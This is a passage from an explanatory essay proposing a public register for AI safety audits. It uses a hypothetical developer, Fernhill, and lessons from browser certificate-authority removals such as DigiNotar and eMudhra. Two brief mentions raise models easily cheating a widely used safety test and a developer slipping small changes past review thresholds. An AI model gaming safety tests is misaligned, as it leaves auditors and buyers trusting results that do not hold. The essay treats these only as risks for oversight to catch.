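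Every redaction should be visibly marked with its subject, rough length and reason, and with the names of any outside bodies that have read the full text. If Fernhill removes four pages about biological weapons and the government has read them, the hospital group can reasonably accept the gap. The group should be suspicious if Fernhill removes 30 pages about "commercial matters" that no outsider has seen. It wouldn't notice either gap in a summary rewritten to read smoothly without the missing pages. Companies and auditors will sometimes disagree about what has to stay secret, and Brundage and colleagues would send those disputes to arbitration.

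### When the audited model is no longer in use

Suppose Fernhill releases a new model every four months and has one audit a year, just after a release. The audited model is the newest for four of the next 12 months, so a buyer who looks up the entry on a random day has a two-in-three chance of reading about a model Fernhill has already replaced.

A fixed expiry date is the simplest remedy, because nobody has to decide whether a particular change matters. But a date early enough for results about the model is too early for the other results. If all of Fernhill's results expired after four months, it would need three full audits a year at about $1 million each, mostly to recheck practices that had probably not changed, such as its safety committee's meetings.

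A new model or a serious incident could trigger a renewal instead. This focuses the work where something has changed, but somebody has to define how big a change must be to count, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on this yet. If the threshold is too low, Fernhill's entry will always be under review and buyers will learn to ignore the warning, but if it is too high, Fernhill could make 20 small changes that each stay below it. Measuring every change against the last version the auditor tested, rather than the previous week's, would catch their combined effect.

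Continuous monitoring uses software to check that the model on sale is still the one the auditor tested and to raise an alarm when its behaviour drifts. This suits products that change every week. But software can't detect whether managers have started to overrule the safety team, and it will miss kinds of drift its designers didn't think to measure.

A register needs all three. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing each part of a company as often as it tends to change, so governance might be reviewed every year or half-year, each release reviewed separately, and the model's behaviour monitored constantly. Under their "live certification", each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and the register flags or downgrades the certificate when one of them changes. Fernhill's two expiry dates follow this principle. If a review limited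 to a new release cost $150,000, one full audit and two such reviews would cost $1.3 million a year, compared with $3 million for three full audits.

"Under review" also needs a time limit. If Fernhill hasn't given the auditor what it needs within, say, 30 days, the result for that model should lapse.

### How browsers decide whom to trust

Web browsers depend on lists of approved companies, and a company can be removed from a list. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser asks for a certificate that proves the site's identity. A company called a *certificate authority* issues the certificate, and Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) explains that Chrome checks whether it recognises the issuer. If it doesn't, the visitor may see a warning.

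The browser maker's list contains *root certificates*, which identify the authorities it trusts directly. The authorities mostly use these to approve *intermediate certificates*, which are used to sign the certificates of individual websites. In 2021, the list for Mozilla's Firefox browser had about 150 roots and nearly 3,000 intermediates, according to the company's *Improving the Quality of Publicly Trusted Intermediate CA Certificates with Enhanced Oversight* (2021). Mozilla holds the owner of a root responsible for every certificate signed beneath it, including those signed by other companies.

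An authority must have regular outside audits to stay on the list. Software checks the auditors' letters. Since 2024, the authority has also had to submit a yearly self-assessment within 92 days of the end of its audit period, according to Mozilla (2023). When something goes wrong, it files a public incident report. Under the rules of the CCADB, a database that the main browser makers share, the authority must file a separate report for each problem and answer any question about a report within a week. It must file again if a problem comes back after it has declared the problem solved.

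An AI register could copy most of this. The public questions would be especially useful, because a developer would have to explain its failures to people who understand them, including its competitors.

Browser makers also remove certificates when nothing has gone wrong. Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles* sets a 15-year age limit for the keys behind root certificates used to authenticate websites, because the certificates themselves often last 25 years or more. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting authorities that use one common type of key, as part of a move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. An AI register would need a similar power in case researchers found that models could easily cheat on a widely used safety test. Every result that depended on the test should then expire on a set date, even if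 the developer had done nothing wrong.

### DigiNotar, 2011

In the summer of 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued themselves more than 500 false certificates in the names of major websites and intelligence agencies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla has distrust for DigiNotar certificates*. A false Google certificate let them pose as Google and read people's email. Investigators found that the attackers had spied on about 300,000 Gmail accounts in Iran, according to ITBusiness.ca's *Microsoft blocks all SSL certificates issued by hacked Dutch firm*.

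DigiNotar had found and cancelled some of the false certificates, but it didn't tell the browser makers. One of the false certificates was for Mozilla's own website. Mozilla removed the company permanently six weeks after DigiNotar's discovery, and Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* lists the failure to tell browser makers as the first reason. DigiNotar went bankrupt soon afterwards.

Mozilla first deleted DigiNotar's root, but browsers could still have accepted the company's certificates if another trusted authority had vouched for them, so Mozilla also had to block them explicitly (Mozilla, 2011). Removing Fernhill from an AI register could leave a similar gap, because a start-up that built its product on Fernhill's model might have its own entry that relies on Fernhill's audit. The register's operator would have to flag that entry on the same day it removed Fernhill's.

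The Dutch government also used DigiNotar. It asked Mozilla to keep trusting the certificates that DigiNotar issued for the state, and Mozilla did so until the government audited the company and changed its mind, according to a copy of Mozilla's announcement on Launchpad. Most government websites came close to shutting down, according to DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011). The interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, worried more about computers that exchanged data automatically, because they would stop communicating (CIO).

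The Dutch government took over DigiNotar's certificate operations so that it could watch for abuse while it moved to other suppliers, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Microsoft blocked DigiNotar for Windows users worldwide but waited another week in the Netherlands at the government's explicit request (Forstrom 2011, *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise*). The delay left Dutch users exposed to a known danger, but it was probably still the right choice, because the known spying was in Iran and a sudden block would certainly have disrupted public services.

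### eMudhra, 2026

On 17 October 2026 a researcher known as Wayne checked the browser makers' shared database and found that eight intermediate certificates from eMudhra, an Indian authority, had very weak secret keys. Each key should have been a random number more than 100 digits long. All eight were below 256, and one was 4, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026). With six of the keys, anyone could have impersonated any website, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

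iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that the flawed certificates had been public for about 18 months, during which eMudhra passed two rounds of audits. The company pointed out that the browsers' rules didn't require it to test the strength of its keys, so the auditors may have checked everything on their list. An audit opinion can be very narrow. emSign, eMudhra's certificate brand, published a report by an auditor who watched all of an earlier key-making session in February 2024, confirmed that it met one criterion and expressly declined to vouch for anything else.

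The public incident reports contained a clue. In June 2025, after the rival authority Sectigo noticed the error, eMudhra reported that it had wrongly signed the lists of cancelled certificates for six of its intermediates (Mozilla Bugzilla, 2025). It then signed the lists again with the same weak keys, according to Apar Gupta, the founder of a digital rights group, in NDTV's *eMudhra Security Lapse Raises Questions Over Audits, Cybersecurity Oversight*. Apparently nobody traced the error to its cause until Wayne found the keys. Publishing incidents helps only if somebody has the time and skill to follow them up, so a register should employ a few people to do that.

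Wayne needed no permission or inside access because the certificates were public. Outsiders have less to check with AI, but a register could publish a digital fingerprint of each audited model whose weights are public. Anyone could then confirm that a copy matched the model the auditor had tested.

Among the browser makers, Mozilla blocked the certificates within three hours, and Google, Apple and Microsoft followed within three days, according to Hindustan Times' *How Bengaluru company's key-making error left gaping holes in web security*. But payment terminals, routers and mobile apps may go on trusting the certificates until someone updates them, and even some of Apple's command-line tools did so until later updates. News of Fernhill's removal would spread even more slowly, because people would have to read it. The hospital group may have filed Fernhill's certificate two years ago and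 not checked the register since. The register should therefore send alerts to everyone who has asked to follow an entry, and publish its data in a form that purchasing software can check automatically.

### Removing a name in stages

About 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing after the eMudhra discovery, through no fault of their owners. The company decided to leave the global business of certifying websites. According to The Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities*, it is offering customers certificates from Sectigo and continuing to run its service for checking whether certificates are still valid until they have moved. Google and Mozilla let eMudhra's other existing certificates run until they expired, but Microsoft set 16 November for removing all of eMudhra's remaining roots, so customers had to work to the earliest date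 that affected them.

Browser makers have a gentler method for authorities that are careless but haven't created an immediate danger. In 2025 Google decided that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary after a pattern of broken rules and unkept promises. According to The Hacker News' *Google Chrome to Distrust Two Certificate Authorities Over Compliance and Conduct Issues* (2025), companies could override the decision on their own computers, and certificates issued by 31 July stayed valid. Website owners could therefore wait until their next renewal to switch. Google's general test, according to its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, is whether an authority brings users more value than risk, so an authority can lose its place even without one major failure.

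In 2024, Google treated Entrust in the same way, though it was a much bigger authority whose customers included the payments company MoneyGram and the accountancy firm EY. 9to5Google's *Chrome will distrust CA certificates from Entrust later this year* (2024) quotes Google as having seen a pattern of failures over six years, which is a long time to tolerate them. The reports don't show that Google gave Entrust extra time because of its size, but an AI register would certainly face pressure to be patient with a developer that thousands of businesses used.

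A rigid deadline can be unfair to customers too. In July 2026 the authority HARICA discovered that some certificates it had issued broke its written policy. According to CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026), the industry's rules gave it five days to cancel them, and users had to get replacements, including some who had just renewed because of an earlier mistake. It would be fairer to keep such a deadline for dangerous faults and allow longer for technical ones, provided someone other than the authority decides which faults are dangerous.

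An AI register could use a scale like this:

| What Fernhill has done | What happens to its entry | What customers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a deadline for correcting a minor fault | A warning appears, with a new deadline | Ask Fernhill about it |
| Released a changed model without a review | The result for that model is suspended | Keep using the audited version if Fernhill still offers it |
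| Repeatedly broken promises to improve | New customers can't rely on the entry after a set date, and existing ones have six months | Plan a move to another supplier |
| Hidden a serious incident, or left customers in immediate danger | Removal the same day, with an explanation | Stop risky uses at once and follow emergency advice |

The scale sets a heavier penalty for hiding an incident than for having one, because Fernhill would have little reason to report anything if both led to removal.

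How long a register should wait before removing an entry depends on how much money the delay would save and how much harm it would allow. Suppose 200 hospitals use Fernhill's model. Replacing it within a week would cost each hospital $100,000 in disrupted work, but replacing it over 13 weeks would cost $20,000, so the extra 12 weeks would save $16 million. If the fault is likely to cause $500,000 of harm a week, the extra harm comes to $6 million and waiting is worthwhile. At $5 million a week, it comes to $60 million and the register should remove the entry at once. When the two sums are close, the register should favour speed, because the hospitals save the money while their patients suffer the harm.

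### Who should run the register

A government register would have the strongest powers. It could compel developers to hand over information, and a developer that objected could go to court. But it would be exposed to political pressure, and buyers would tend to read any official list as an endorsement.

An industry body could start sooner and pay experts well. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have both advantages. But its founders would be among the first developers on any register, and few buyers would believe that it was willing to remove one of them.

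Browser makers' lists of certificate authorities have worked partly because the authorities don't run the lists. Browser makers answer to people who use the web, and suffer if a bad authority harms those people. They aren't entirely neutral, since Google also has its own certificate authority. The closest equivalents in AI would be insurers, hospitals and government buyers, but none of them has the staff or technical knowledge that Google and Mozilla have.

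The best body to run the register is probably a non-profit whose rules a government approves, with a board drawn mostly from organisations that rely on audits. This is close to the oversight body that Brundage and colleagues describe, which could run a public "live AI assurance tracker" listing each company's safety policies, lead auditor and latest audit conclusions. They suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single government captures the body. They would also give many seats to people from outside the AI and auditing industries.

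Funding should come from several sources for the same reason. If six developers funded the register equally, it would lose 17% of its income if one left in anger. If insurers, large buyers and governments covered half, it would lose only 8%. Developers should commit to several years at a time and owe the fee whether or not they pass, so that the register doesn't earn more by being lenient.

Developers also need a way to appeal, because a mistaken removal could ruin a small company. Fernhill should get written reasons and a chance to correct factual errors, and people who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal within a few weeks. In urgent cases, the removal should take effect before the appeal is heard. The entry can show "removed, appeal pending" with a link to Fernhill's reply, so that appealing doesn't hide the problem.

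Competition law is a serious risk for any register in which rivals judge each other. In the 1970s the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a non-profit, published a safety code for boilers. An executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on one of its committees and helped obtain an official letter suggesting that a small competitor's product was unsafe. His company's sales staff then showed the letter to customers. The competitor, Hydrolevel, sued, and in 1982 the US Supreme Court held the society itself liable under antitrust law, although it had gained nothing from the scheme.

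An AI register could easily repeat this mistake, because the people best able to judge a model often work for its developer's competitors. They can help write the general criteria, but they shouldn't see a rival's confidential files or vote on its entry. The criteria should be public, and any developer that meets them should be able to join for a reasonable fee. Each customer should decide for itself whether to buy from unlisted companies, since an agreement among competitors to shut them out could be an illegal boycott.

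### Whether absence should count against a developer

A buyer can infer more from a missing name when more of the careful developers have joined. Suppose again that 700 of 1,000 developers are careful. In its first year, the register lists 10% of the careful developers and 1% of the careless ones. An unlisted developer then has a 68% chance of being careful, only slightly below the 70% a buyer would assume without the register. If the register later lists 90% of the careful developers and 10% of the careless ones, that chance falls to 21%.

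So buyers should largely ignore a company's absence from the register at first, and take it more seriously as the register fills up. Even then, an unlisted company may be too small to afford the audit, or may still be waiting for a qualified auditor. The hospital group could ask such a supplier for the facts an entry would contain and judge the answers itself. Regulators should be more cautious than buyers and not treat absence from a voluntary list as evidence of wrongdoing. If lawmakers want absence to have legal consequences, they should make listing compulsory and decide openly which companies to exempt.

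The register can help by distinguishing companies that never applied from those still waiting and those refused or removed. It should also record when a company withdraws after the audit has begun. Otherwise Fernhill could read a damning draft report, withdraw, and look the same as a company that had never applied.
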